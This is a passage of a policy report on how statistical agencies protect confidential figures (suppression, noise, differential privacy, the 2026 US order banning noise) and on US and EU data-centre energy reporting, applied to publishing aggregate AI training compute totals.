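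Revisions can also expose a withheld figure if the agency hides different cells the second time. In the hardware table, withholding tools and paint was safe, and so was withholding tools and timber. But if the first release used one pattern and the revision used the other, readers could take North's timber sales from the first and its paint sales from the second, subtract both from its total of 100, and find that its tool sales were 40. The agency can prevent this by keeping the old pattern, even if a new one would withhold less information. Ritchie and Smith say that agencies generally check new tables against earlier years by hand, if they do it at all, and that anyone could easily write a program to spot the inconsistencies.

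The Census Bureau published 1,513 separate releases from its 2012 economic census, and any of them could have weakened the protection of an earlier one. Changing the categories makes the figures even harder to protect. When the bureau produced tables linking the new industry classification of 1997 to the old one, it had to coordinate the hidden cells under both. It managed this only for very large areas, and even there it withheld more than it needed to.

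One agency can unknowingly reveal figures that another has withheld. The Indiana centre filled gaps in the QCEW with County Business Patterns data because the Census Bureau and the BLS do not always withhold the same cells. The QCEW data alone have 54 owners, made up of the states, some territories and the BLS, and each can publish its own figures. Webb and colleagues point out that if Pennsylvania released extra data about its businesses, readers might combine them with the national tables to work out figures for companies in New York.

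The BLS can coordinate its complementary suppressions with the states, but it can't foresee every table that others might publish. It avoids producing new statistics from the QCEW because it can't tell how they would affect the cells it has already hidden. For compute, the obvious risk is that an energy agency publishes electricity use for a region where one developer has most of the data centres.

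The letter D can also be informative, because the Census Bureau prints the number of establishments beside it in economic census tables. If a county has 12 stores and a D, the bureau cannot have withheld the figure for lack of respondents. Either one or two stores dominate the county's sales, or the D is a complementary suppression that protects another cell. Agencies use the same mark for both, so readers cannot tell which reason applies.

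This ambiguity disappears when a table has only one number. If an agency published only a yearly compute total for a dozen developers, and one year it printed a D instead, the D could not be protecting another cell. Readers would reasonably conclude that one or two developers now used far more compute than the rest, and most readers could guess which.

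## Adding random noise, and the 2026 US order against it

An agency that changes its figures by small random amounts before publishing them never has to print a D. Statisticians call this noise infusion. The US Census Bureau has protected some of its business statistics this way since the early 2000s, and it used a different form of noise for the 2020 population census. In June 2026 the Commerce Department, which oversees the bureau, banned the practice.

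### Multiplying every company's figures

In the 1990s, Evans, Zayatz and Slanta proposed a method for business data in *Using Noise for Disclosure Limitation of Establishment Tabular Data*. The bureau gives each company a secret factor close to either 0.9 or 1.1 and multiplies the company's figures by it before adding up totals, so every company's figure changes by roughly 10%. These percentages are illustrative, because the bureau keeps the real ones secret. If a company with sales of 40 is alone in a cell, the total comes out near 36 or 44. In a cell with many companies, the increases and decreases mostly cancel. If 100 companies of equal size each received 0.9 or 1.1 at random, their total would typically be off by only 1%.

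Evans and colleagues sort the companies by industry, area and size before assigning factors. They choose the direction of the first company's change at random. If its figures go up, those of the second and third go down, those of the fourth and fifth go up, and so on. The changes to companies of similar size in the same industry therefore tend to offset each other more than they would by chance.

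Here is the method applied to Elm and Fern, the two invented counties with four hardware chains each, and to a third, Glen, where one chain has sales of 96 and the others have 2, 1 and 1. True total sales are 100 in each county.

| Sales ($ million) | Largest × 1.1 | Second × 0.9 | Third × 0.9 | Fourth × 1.1 | Total with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elm | 66 | 22.5 | 9 | 5.5 | 103 |
| Fern | 66 | 31.5 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 102.4 |
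| Glen | 105.6 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 109.4 |

Glen's total changes most, as it should, because the true total would almost reveal the largest chain's sales. Fern's second-largest chain could use the true total to estimate its rival's sales of 60 at 65. The noisy total would give it a less accurate estimate of 67.4. But if the bureau had happened to reverse all four directions, the total would have been 97.6 and the estimate 62.6, closer to the truth than with no noise. The chain couldn't know that its estimate had improved, which gives its rival some protection. Still, noise works less reliably when two large companies share a cell, and a table of AI developers would probably have many such cells.

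Evans and colleagues proposed printing a flag instead of a number in any cell that failed the disclosure test or that the noise had changed by 7% or more. Readers could often recover the missing number by subtraction, but they would get only the noisy version. The bureau would therefore not need to withhold safe cells to protect unsafe ones, or to track which cells it had hidden in earlier tables.

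The method adjusts the figures for all of a company's sites in the same direction, because otherwise the errors could cancel and reveal the company's true total. It also keeps that direction from year to year, with a slightly different factor each time, so that the noise doesn't obscure trends. This would suit forecasters of training compute, who care most about growth, but it could also reveal a developer's growth rate. If a developer with a cell to itself quadrupled its compute while its factor went from 1.10 to 1.12, the published total would grow 4.07-fold, which is within 2% of the true growth.

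### How accurate the noisy figures were

Evans and colleagues tested the method on a survey of companies' research and development spending, using a table that covered 26 industry groups and separated federal money from companies' own. They added noise 1,000 times with different random factors. In every cell, the average of the 1,000 results was within 0.4% of the true value, so the noise didn't push figures consistently up or down. The typical change in a single run depended on the kind of cell:

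| Cells in the test table | Number | Average change | Typically changed by 7% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe to publish | 11 | 11.1% | 10 |
| Safe, but withheld under suppression to protect others | 12 | 2.8% | 0 |
| Safe, and published under suppression | 54 | 3.3% | 7 |

The main gain was that the bureau could publish 12 safe cells that suppression would have hidden. But most of the 54 cells that suppression would have left exact became slightly wrong, and seven became quite wrong. The figure for total research spending varied by about 2% from run to run. The bureau could avoid that by fixing the grand totals at their true values and adjusting the other cells to fit. This adjustment moved only seven of the 77 cells across the 7% line.

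Evans and colleagues acknowledged that some companies might not think a 10% change was enough protection, and that others might resent preparing careful answers only for the bureau to add noise to them. They also warned that noise does little for a table in which most of the withheld cells are themselves unsafe to publish. Only publishing less detail helps with such a table, and a compute table with a handful of respondents would probably be one.

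By 2019 the bureau was using noise for County Business Patterns, the Commodity Flow Survey and several other business products (McKenna and Haubach, 2019, *Legacy Techniques and Current Research in Disclosure Avoidance*). It kept suppression for the main economic census.

### Differential privacy

Multiplying by hidden factors sets no overall limit on what someone could learn by combining many tables. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and three other computer scientists introduced in 2006, does. It requires that changing any one respondent's filing can only slightly change the probability of any published result. Formally, let M be the agency's procedure for producing a statistic, and let D and D′ be two sets of filings that differ in one respondent's filing. Then for every set of possible results S,

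Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S]

The agency chooses ε (epsilon), and a smaller value gives more protection. With ε = 1, no published figure can be more than about 2.7 times as likely under one version of a developer's filing as under another. Suppose a rival thinks a developer is equally likely to have used 10 or 40 units of compute. After seeing the published figure, the rival can be at most 73% sure of either. This limit holds however much the rival knows about the other developers.

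Differential privacy is a standard that many methods can meet. The simplest is the Laplace mechanism, in which the agency calculates the true answer and adds a random number. Small random numbers are the most likely, and the probability falls off exponentially in both directions. The spread of the noise depends on a scale, b:

b = largest possible influence of one respondent ÷ ε

The standard deviation, a common measure of the typical error, is about 1.41 × b. One respondent can change a total by any amount unless the agency caps each filing, counting any larger value as the cap. The agency has to choose the cap without looking at the filings, because a cap based on them could reveal the largest one.

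Each release also weakens the protection. If an agency published five yearly totals, each with ε = 1, the limit on what someone could learn by combining them would be the weaker one for ε = 5.

### The attack on the 2010 census

The Census Bureau adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census after its own staff attacked the 2010 census tables using reconstruction, which means treating published totals as equations and solving them for the individual records.

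*An American privacy emergency*, an open letter by Dwork with six co-signatories, gives a small example. A county has two towns, each with one brewery and one bottling company. Suppose the agency publishes total employment for each town (20 in the north and 25 in the south), for the two breweries (32), and for the two publicly traded companies, which are the northern brewery and the southern bottler (17). Adding the last two totals counts the northern brewery twice and each southern company once. The northern brewery therefore has (32 + 17 − 25) ÷ 2 = 12 employees, and the other three figures follow by subtraction.

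Each total in the example covers only two companies, so it would fail any of the usual tests. But larger totals can also reveal individual companies' figures. If an agency published four totals for four companies, each leaving out a different one, every total would cover three companies, and readers could still work out all four companies' figures. With eight AI developers, eight exact totals would be enough to work out every developer's figure, as long as none of the totals could be calculated from the others.

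The 2010 census gave an attacker far more equations than that. McKenna and Haubach put the total at 5.4 billion or more published statistics, for 308 million people. In 2019 John Abowd, then the bureau's chief scientist, reported that staff had used some of the tables to reconstruct a record of every resident's census block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. Of these records, 46% matched a real one exactly, and 71% matched when the age was allowed to differ by a year. By linking the records to commercial databases that contained names, staff had correctly identified 17% of the population, about 52 million people.

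Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper objected in 2022 that many of these matches could be luck, since a guess at age and sex will often fit someone on a populous block. Abowd and colleagues responded in a 2023 paper, *The 2010 Census Confidentiality Protections Failed, Here's How and Why*. They found that if ages were grouped into 38 bands, an attacker could be certain of having reconstructed every record correctly in 70% of blocks, home to 97 million people. Within those blocks, the attacker could infer with 95% accuracy the race and ethnicity of 3.4 million people who differed from most of their neighbours. Luck doesn't explain that result, because guessing works worst for people unlike their neighbours.

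### Why eight companies are too few

Suppose eight developers file their training compute, the agency caps each filing at 50 units, and the true total is 124. With ε = 1, the noise has a scale of 50 units and a standard deviation of about 71. The published total would be off by more than 35 units half the time and below zero about one time in 25.

The noise depends on the cap and on ε, not on the number of respondents. If 2,000 companies with the same average filing reported under the same cap, their total would be 31,000 and a typical error of 71 would be about 0.2% of it. With eight companies, the same error is 57% of the total. Unequal sizes make this worse, because the noise has to be large enough to hide the biggest developer, which may account for a large part of the total.

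The agency could reduce the noise by choosing a larger ε. A typical error of 10% of the total would require an ε of about 5.7, but a rival who had thought two figures equally likely could then become 99.7% sure of one of them. A lower cap would also reduce the noise. With a cap of 20, the standard deviation would be 28, but the agency would count every larger filing as 20, so the total would leave out much of the compute that forecasters most want to know about.

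Counts are much easier to protect:

| Statistic, with ε = 1 | Most one developer can add | Standard deviation of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Total compute | 50 units | 71 units |
| Number of developers above a threshold | 1 | 1.4 |
| Number of models above a threshold, at most five per developer | 5 | 7 |

If the agency rounded the noisy number of developers to the nearest whole number, the result would be exactly right 39% of the time and within one 78% of the time. That is only modestly informative for a table of eight companies, but it would show whether two developers or seven had passed a threshold. The count of models would be far less useful, because an error of 7 is large when the maximum is 40.

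Differential privacy also gives companies more protection than business statistics usually do. It hides whether a developer used 50 units or none, while the p-percent rule only stops a rival from estimating the developer's figure to within, say, 15%. An agency could design noise to protect only differences of up to 7.5 units (15% of the cap), which would reduce the standard deviation to about 11 units, or 9% of the total. Readers might still learn that one developer was far ahead of the others, but not its exact figure.

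Multiplying each filing by 0.9 or 1.1 would be at least as accurate, with an error of no more than 12.4 units. But if a cell contained only one developer, the published figure would differ from its filing by only 10%, making it far more precise than outside estimates of training compute.

### What the Commerce Department ordered

The department's order DAO 216-26 took effect on 4 June 2026. Under its text, the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), it applies to statistics that the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publish. BEA compiles the national accounts and surveys companies about foreign investment. The order ranks the methods these two agencies may use:

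1. Coarsening is the preferred method for all their statistics.
2. Suppression is a last resort, for cases where the law prohibits coarsening or where coarsening would substantially defeat a statistic's accuracy or usability.
3. Noise infusion "shall not be used for any statistical product".

The order defines noise infusion as changing a dataset by adding random values to some entries. It leaves confidentiality law in place. Before releasing each product, the heads of both agencies must work with the department's lawyers to check which laws apply to it.

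The order doesn't list the banned techniques. *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (Jarosz, Lee and Dick, 2026) summarises what Census Bureau leaders told a statistics conference on 2 August. The bureau reads the ban as covering differential privacy, random changes to records, most uses of synthetic data, and swapping, in which staff exchange the details of similar households in different places. The bureau used swapping in the 1990, 2000 and 2010 censuses. It may still use methods that involve chance but leave the underlying records intact, such as publishing from a random sample or rounding up or down at random. This distinction is imprecise, since adding Laplace noise to a finished total also leaves the records intact.

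### The department's reasons and the objections

The department argues that noise damages trust in official figures. Its spokesperson Kristen Eichamer told NPR that "indiscriminate use" of noise had cast doubt on the integrity of the department's products (Michigan Public, *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*, 2026). NPR asked for examples and got no reply. Bureau leaders added at the August conference that noise is hard to explain to the public. They regard the balance between accuracy, detail and confidentiality as a policy choice, and the department has now put accuracy first.

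The case against adding noise has some merit. Early tests of the 2020 census method alarmed many people who use census data, and Alabama sued to stop it, then dropped the case. Scott Aaronson, the computer scientist who published Dwork's letter on his blog, agreed in the comments that differential privacy can produce absurd results, such as precincts with negative populations or a few dozen residents on Liberty Island. Obviously false official figures are hard to defend, even when the larger totals built from them are accurate.

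Most critics reply that banning noise won't produce the same tables with exact numbers. Goldschlag, an economist who worked at the bureau for nearly 17 years, shares the aim of more precise data but expects the government to publish less data overall. A county with a few breweries might lose its employment figure and appear only in a state total. According to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026), bureau officials have conceded that the ban will make some data impossible to publish. Rounding also introduces errors, and *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products”* (2026), from APDU, an association of people who use public data, argues that modern methods are often more accurate than rounding.

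Others object to how the department made the decision. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) points out that the order took effect immediately, with no public comment, and overrode the agencies' experts. Johnson and Bowen, in *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*, add that the order moves the bureau back towards the standards of the 1980 census, which the bureau's simulated attacks had shown to be inadequate. Brookings' *What's the noise?* reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has asked whether the department had enough technical evidence.

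Dwork and the co-signatories, who include Abowd, go further and call the order political. They link it to a campaign to use census answers to establish people's citizenship status, which noise makes harder. Jarosz and colleagues report that leaked plans for the 2030 census cite the order as a reason to drop questions on race, ethnicity and sexual orientation. These charges are serious but concern data about people. For business data, Goldschlag's objection that readers will get fewer figures is stronger.

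### What the two agencies have done since June

BEA had researched noise and, by its own account, "was poised to go that route". After the order, it immediately switched to grouping and rounding, which it used in a release on new foreign direct investment on 10 June. BEA says the new method lets it publish more data while protecting companies. Dwork and the co-signatories dispute this, because coarsening removes detail by definition. Both claims could be true, since readers may learn more from rounded and grouped figures than from the D's that BEA used to print, but less than they would have learned from noisy figures. BEA's experience is a useful precedent for compute because foreign investment data also come from companies, and a single large deal can dominate a cell.

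Some Census Bureau products have barely changed. *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy*, which the bureau last revised in August, explains that suppression already protects most of its economic indicators. The Quarterly Financial Report is going back to suppression. County Business Patterns has no replacement method yet. Some statistics on jobs and workers will keep the added noise for now because the bureau's agreements with the states that supply the data require it. Jarosz and colleagues count 12 such states.

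The order caused more trouble for the American Community Survey, a large yearly survey of households. On 4 August the Census Bureau (2026) announced that it couldn't yet give a date for the 2025 results because it was still working out how to comply. It later scheduled them for 29 October, according to one of its bulletins. On 4 December it said it aimed to publish the survey's five-year estimates in January 2027. It expects to phase out noise from the survey completely by 2029, and in mid-2027 it plans to release trial tables showing how it might protect the 2030 census.

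The department could revoke the order under a later administration, but the bureau would still have lost years of preparation for the 2030 census, and it had already lost some of its expertise to government staff cuts. The Data Rescue Project's *The Government Just Banned Math (only mildly hyperbolic)* cites an NPR correspondent's report that the bureau had taken down several web pages that mentioned noise or differential privacy.

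### Whether the order would reach compute figures

Other parts of the Commerce Department would be more likely than the Census Bureau to collect compute filings. The Bureau of Industry and Security proposed the unfinished 2024 reporting rule, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology houses the department's AI testing centre. The order names neither agency, so either could add noise to a compute total without violating the order. But one sentence in the order is broader than its stated scope: "Any use of noise infusion is inconsistent with the Department's policies." Relying on the stated scope would therefore be risky, and the commerce secretary could extend the ban with another order.

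The ban would apply if the Census Bureau collected compute figures under Title 13 and published the totals. But the order exempts work that the two agencies do for paying clients, provided it uses no data protected by their own confidentiality laws. The Bureau of Industry and Security might therefore be able to collect filings under a different law and pay the Census Bureau to turn them into totals with added noise.

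The order does not cover the European Commission or agencies in other departments, such as the Energy Information Administration and the Bureau of Labor Statistics, but it may still affect them. Census Bureau leaders said at the August conference that the White House budget office, which coordinates federal statistics, had repeatedly raised concerns about noise. APDU notes that other agencies often adopt methods the bureau has developed, so they may have fewer new ones to borrow.

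The ban would matter little for a total covering eight developers, because noise strong enough for a meaningful ε would make the total useless anyway. It would matter more for a count of developers above a threshold, and it would rule out multiplying each filing by a hidden factor. Random rounding could make up for some of this loss. If an agency rounded the total of 124 to a multiple of 50, it could publish 150 with a probability of 48% and 100 with a probability of 52%, so that the published figure would be right on average. A reader who saw 100 would know only that the true total was between 50 and 150, whereas ordinary rounding would narrow it to between 75 and 125. The agency would have to publish the same rounded figure every time, since anyone who saw both 100 and 150 for the same year would know that the total lay between them.

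## Data-centre energy reporting in the United States and Europe

Energy reporting by data centres, where developers train their models, is the closest existing case to an official total for training compute. Electricity is easier to measure than compute because utilities already meter and bill it. The European Union has required data centres to report their energy use since 2024, and the United States proposed a national survey in November 2026. Both chose to publish totals and keep each site's figures confidential.

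### The American pilots and Form EIA-872

The US government currently relies on estimates of how much electricity data centres use. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) puts the total for 2023 at about 176 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 4.4% of the country's electricity. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory modelled that figure largely from the number of servers sold and the power each one draws. The Department of Energy has said the share could reach 6.7% to 12% by 2028, as Edwards reported in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (2026). Utilities need more precise figures to decide how many power stations and lines to build. *Information is Power* (2026), a report from the American advocacy group ARI, argues for more transparency about data centres.

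The Energy Information Administration (EIA) began with three voluntary pilot studies in March 2026. It ran web surveys in Texas and Washington state and interviewed companies in person in Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. EIA (2026) identified 196 companies that operated data centres in these areas and planned to ask each about at least one site. The questions covered energy sources, electricity use, servers, cooling and the building.

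In a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren on 9 April, EIA (2026) said the answers would be used to improve its questionnaire and would not be official statistics. Each site would get only some of the questions, to save companies work. EIA wanted answers by May and planned a second round in at least three more states, to finish by the end of September. Pilots like these can show whether companies can answer the questions, but they can't produce a total, because a company with 20 data centres might report on only one.

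On 27 November EIA proposed the full survey, Form EIA-872. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) sets out the main terms:

- It would cover every US data centre designed for at least 1 megawatt (MW) of computing equipment.
- EIA expects about 1,400 respondents, each filing once a year.
- The survey would start in 2027 and ask about the previous year.
- EIA would protect the filings under CIPSEA, the law that reserves them for statistics, and publish only aggregated figures.
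- The public can comment until 26 January 2027.

EIA estimates that respondents would spend 12,200 hours a year on the form, at a total cost of $1,158,268. That is about nine hours and $830 each, which is tiny compared with the cost of running even a small data centre. A compute form would probably take longer the first time, since developers would have to work out which runs and experiments to include, but the cost would be no more of an obstacle than it is for EIA's form.

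A site can be a whole building or a clearly separate part of one, including its power and cooling equipment. A campus whose buildings share power and cooling also counts as a site, according to *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), an article from the Taiwanese business news service 商傳媒. Operators therefore cannot avoid the survey by treating each hall on a large campus as a separate small site.

EIA has not published an itemised list of questions with the proposal, saying only that it would collect energy consumption and "energy-related physical and operational characteristics". EIA asked for server metrics in the pilots, so it might also do so in the final form. For anyone interested in AI, whether it will is the most important open question about the survey, because compute is hard to estimate from energy use without information about the chips.

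### Whether companies will have to answer

The proposal doesn't say whether filing will be mandatory. EIA told Warren in April that it "currently" planned a mandatory survey. It has the power to require responses under the Federal Energy Administration Act of 1974, which obliges businesses engaged in "major energy consumption" to give the government information it asks for. EIA's survey of manufacturers is already mandatory. But the new form would belong to its commercial buildings programme, whose existing survey is voluntary for the people who own and run the buildings.

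Filing will therefore probably be mandatory, but no company has to file yet. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, EIA must first consider the public's comments, then publish a second notice and send the form to the White House budget office for approval. Until that office gives the form a control number, the government can't penalise anyone for ignoring it. EIA published the first notice for another new survey, an annual survey of manufacturers' energy use (Form EIA-847), in February 2026 and the second in May (EIA, 2026). At that pace, the second notice for the data-centre survey would appear in about February or March 2027.

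A mandatory survey would matter most for the largest operators. A single AI campus can draw as much power as hundreds of 1 MW sites. If its owner ignored a voluntary form, EIA would have few similar sites from which to estimate its electricity use.

### What Congress added in December

Congress has created a second source of data through the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), a law of nearly 500 pages that mainly speeds up permits for energy projects. The Senate passed it by 62 votes to 33 in November. Blum's *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth* (2026) reported its final approval on 1 December, and The White House's *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026) announced that the president had signed it two days later.

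The act requires EIA to change Form EIA-861 to cover sites with large computing loads, according to 商傳媒. Utilities file this form every year to report how much electricity they sold to homes, businesses and factories. As Edwards notes, a fact sheet from Senator Martin Heinrich, one of the bill's sponsors, says utilities will have to report sales to data centres separately. The act also directs federal regulators to make large data centres pay for their electricity and for the grid upgrades they need. Separate sales figures would help the public judge whether data centres are paying these costs.

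Data-centre operators would fill in EIA-872, while utilities fill in EIA-861, so an operator that ignored the first form would still appear in the second. EIA could therefore check operators' answers against the utilities' reports, much as an agency could check compute filings against cloud companies' records. The check would be incomplete, though, because utilities don't record power that a data centre generates for itself. EIA asked about on-site generation in its pilots.

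The utility form could also reveal information that the survey keeps confidential. EIA publishes most Form EIA-861 data by named utility. If a small rural utility serves only one data centre, its sales to data centres equal that site's purchases from the grid. CIPSEA would protect the figure filed by the operator, but not the same figure filed by the utility. EIA could prevent this by grouping small utilities or withholding their data-centre sales, if the act allows it.

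Even state totals could reveal one company's data when compared with other published figures. Suppose the survey showed that data centres in one state used 5.0 TWh, and utilities there reported selling them 4.2 TWh. The 0.8 TWh difference would be roughly what the data centres generated for themselves. If only one company in the state had its own gas turbines, readers would know approximately how much power those turbines produced. EIA plans to produce national statistics from the survey, which would make such comparisons harder. A national total for 1,400 sites should also pass the usual disclosure tests easily, even after EIA groups the sites by owner.

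Other regulators are collecting similar data. 商傳媒 reports that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees the interstate grid, has approved a requirement for utilities to list customers that draw 50 MW or more in a large-load register. The body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid has proposed rules for computing sites of the same size. Any AI campus large enough to train a leading model would probably be on such a list. EIA would have to consider what these regulators might publish before it released detailed tables.

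### The European database

The EU already requires reporting under its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive, which applies to data centres whose computing equipment has an installed power demand of at least 500 kilowatts, half the proposed American threshold. The directive exempts sites that serve only defence or civil protection. A European Commission regulation of March 2024 requires each operator to report the site's owner and location, its energy and water use, how much renewable energy it buys, how much waste heat it passes on for reuse, and the capacity of its servers and storage. Operators first had to file by September 2024 and must now file by 15 May each year.

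The Commission puts the filings in a European database, but the public can see only figures for each country and for the EU as a whole. They cover the number of data centres reporting, their distribution by size, their total installed power, and their total energy and water use. They also include averages of four ratios, such as how much electricity a site uses for each unit that reaches its computing equipment. None of these figures measures computing. The form includes server capacity, but in a measure designed for ordinary processors, which would be of little use for AI chips.

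An early count found that about 770 sites had reported, which was 36% of those eligible. That implies roughly 2,140 eligible sites, of which about 1,370 had not filed. The published energy total therefore covers only the sites that reported, and readers can't tell how far it falls short of the true total. If the 770 sites used 20 gigawatt-hours each, the published total would be 15.4 TWh. The true total would be about 43 TWh if the missing sites used the same amount each, or about 29 TWh if they used half as much.

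Missing filings also distort growth figures. If 1,000 sites reported the next year with the same average use, the total would rise by 30% although no site had used more electricity. The Commission can correct for this by comparing only sites that filed in both years, but outside researchers don't have the figures for individual sites.

| | US Form EIA-872 | EU database |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest site covered | 1 MW of computing equipment | 500 kilowatts of computing equipment |
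| Number of sites | About 1,400 expected | About 770 reporting, of roughly 2,140 eligible |
| Duty to file | Planned, but not yet in force | In force |
| Basis for secrecy | CIPSEA, an act of Congress | A clause in a Commission regulation |
| What the public sees | National statistics | Totals and averages for each country and the EU |

National totals conceal individual sites' data well in Germany or the Netherlands, which have many data centres, but less well in a country with only two or three. An average for the largest size group could describe a single building. The same few companies own many of Europe's biggest sites, so the Commission would have to count owners as well as buildings when it checks whether a figure could reveal confidential data.

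### The dispute over the secrecy clause

A clause in the 2024 regulation requires the Commission and member states to keep all information about individual data centres confidential. The clause originated in wording that Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a technology trade association, proposed to the Commission.

Companies defend confidentiality on grounds of commercial secrecy and security. The commercial argument has some force, because anyone who knows a site's capacity and yearly energy use can estimate how busy it is, and a company that rents out server space would not want customers to know if half of it is empty. It applies less well to other items on the form, such as water use. The security argument is strongest for details of backup power and weakest for the yearly electricity use of a large building whose location is well known.

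Sources at the Commission fear that companies would report less if their figures became public. Statistical agencies have made the same argument for more than a century, and it is usually sound. The evidence for it here is poor, since almost two-thirds of eligible sites failed to report even with the confidentiality clause in place. Even fewer might have reported without the clause, but reporting is a legal duty, and national governments could raise the response rate by enforcing it.

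Journalists, lawyers and members of the European Parliament call the clause unlawful, and one argument for their view comes from the directive itself. The directive tells member states to require data centres to make their information public, except where EU or national law protects trade secrets and confidentiality. Secrecy is therefore an exception under the directive, but the clause applies it to everything. The Commission wrote the clause in a regulation that supplements the directive, and it has no power to contradict the directive there. However, the directive also says that the European database should be public "on an aggregated level", which supports the Commission's decision to publish only totals from it.

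The Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty that the EU has joined, provides another argument against blanket confidentiality. It gives the public a right to environmental information held by governments. An authority can withhold information to protect commercial secrets, but it has to weigh that interest against the public's interest in disclosure. A clause that makes every figure confidential in advance prevents authorities from weighing the two.

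EU law goes further for information about emissions into the environment, which authorities generally can't withhold on commercial grounds. This resembles the American rule that made factories' emission data public. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice interpreted "emissions" broadly in two cases about pesticides, but it said that not all information linked to emissions counts. Most of the pollution from a data centre's electricity comes from power stations elsewhere, so information about its energy use might not qualify. The critics therefore have a stronger case when they object that the clause is a blanket one than when they rely on the emissions rule.

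A compute total would raise some of the same questions, but a law on compute could avoid much of the conflict. The EU created its database under a law meant to make data centres more transparent, then added secrecy in more detailed rules. EIA proposed to collect its figures under a statistical law, so companies and the public would know from the start that it would publish only aggregated figures. Training compute is also much harder to describe as environmental information than electricity or water use.

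### From megawatts to FLOP

Converting an energy total into training compute requires several assumptions. The calculation should start from the electricity that data centres used rather than from installed power, which the EU also publishes. Installed power is the most that their computing equipment could draw.

A hypothetical region's data centres draw 1,000 MW on average, or 8.76 TWh over a year. The computing equipment receives 80% of this power, and the rest goes to cooling and other losses. A quarter of the power that reaches the equipment runs servers with AI chips. Each chip draws 1.25 kilowatts, including its share of the rest of the server, and can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. Both chip figures are close to those for Nvidia's H100, released in 2022. The chips achieve 40% of full speed, and developers use half of the chips' time for training and half for serving, which means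 running finished models for customers.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Power for computing equipment | 1,000 MW × 80% | 800 MW |
| Power for AI servers | 800 MW × 25% | 200 MW |
| Number of AI chips | 200 MW ÷ 1.25 kilowatts | 160,000 |
| Operations in a year at full speed | 160,000 × 10¹⁵ × 31.5 million seconds | 5.0 × 10²⁷ |
| Operations actually performed | 5.0 × 10²⁷ × 40% | 2.0 × 10²⁷ |
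| **Training compute** | 2.0 × 10²⁷ × 50% | **1.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP** |

The result is about twice Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, but quite different assumptions would also be reasonable. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, performs about half as many operations for the same energy, and its Blackwell chips, from 2024, perform nearly twice as many. Developers can roughly double the speed again by calculating with less precise numbers. Training may run at 20% to 60% of full speed. The division between training and serving is even less certain, because developers rarely publish it.

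The next table changes one assumption at a time and then combines them.

| Assumption | Low value | High value | Training compute (10²⁷ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip efficiency | Half | Double | 0.5 to 2.0 |
| Utilisation (share of full speed) | 20% | 60% | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Share of AI computing used for training | 20% | 80% | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| These three together | All low | All high | 0.1 to 4.8 |
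| AI servers' share of computing power | 10% | 50% | 0.4 to 2.0 |
| All four together | All low | All high | 0.04 to 9.6 |

With all four assumptions at their extremes, the highest estimate is 240 times the lowest. The extremes are unlikely to coincide, and if the four errors are independent, a more realistic range is about 0.16 to 2.5, or roughly a factor of four either way. That uncertainty is only slightly larger than the factor of three that Epoch AI allows for its best estimates of individual models. But the regional figure covers all developers' training, including small models, failed runs and image generators, so it is much less informative about any particular model or developer.

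The uncertainty comes from what happens inside the building, so a more accurate meter would not help. A chip that is waiting for data still draws a good part of its usual power, so low utilisation barely lowers the electricity bill. A yearly total also does not distinguish training from serving. Hourly readings might do so, since customers' use rises and falls over the day while a training run continues through the night. Neither the EU nor the EIA publishes hourly figures for data centres.

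The conversion gives a very vague estimate when applied to the whole United States. Data centres used 176 TWh in 2023, an average of about 20,000 MW. Berkeley Lab estimated that AI servers accounted for more than 40 TWh of this, so a share of about a quarter is reasonable. Assuming chips half as efficient as the H100, because many were older, the same calculation gives about 10²⁸ FLOP of training in one year. Epoch AI's figures for 25 of the largest models, trained over several years, add up to about an eighth of that. The energy total can't show whether the difference comes from experiments and smaller models or from an estimate that is several times too high.

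If the energy form also asked operators for the number and type of their AI chips, analysts would no longer have to guess the chips' efficiency or AI's share of the computing power. Only utilisation and the share used for training would remain uncertain, and the range for the invented region would narrow from 0.04–9.6 to 0.2–2.4. EIA could add these two questions to the server section of Form EIA-872. However, operators that rent data-centre space to other companies might not know the answers, because the servers belong to their tenants.

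### Where energy figures are useful

Energy totals are more useful for setting an upper limit on compute than for estimating it. If the invented region's data centres did nothing but train AI models, on chips twice as efficient as the H100 and at 60% of full speed, they could perform about 2.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year. If the region's compute filings added up to more than that, the total would have to be wrong. The same calculation limits a data centre that draws 100 MW on average to 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year.

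A site at the American threshold of 1 MW of computing equipment can run 800 of the chips in the example. If they trained models all year at 40% of full speed, they would perform about 10²⁵ operations, which is the EU's threshold for models with systemic risk. Form EIA-872 would therefore cover almost any single site that could train such a model within a year, although developers with more efficient chips could train one at a slightly smaller site.

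Energy totals can understate growth in compute because chips become more efficient. If a region's AI servers used 20% more electricity than the year before and the average chip became 40% more efficient, compute would rise by 68%, most of which would not show up in the electricity figures. A wrong assumption about utilisation would cancel out if it stayed equally wrong every year, but a change in the balance between training and serving would distort the trend further. That balance can change quickly when a developer releases a popular product.

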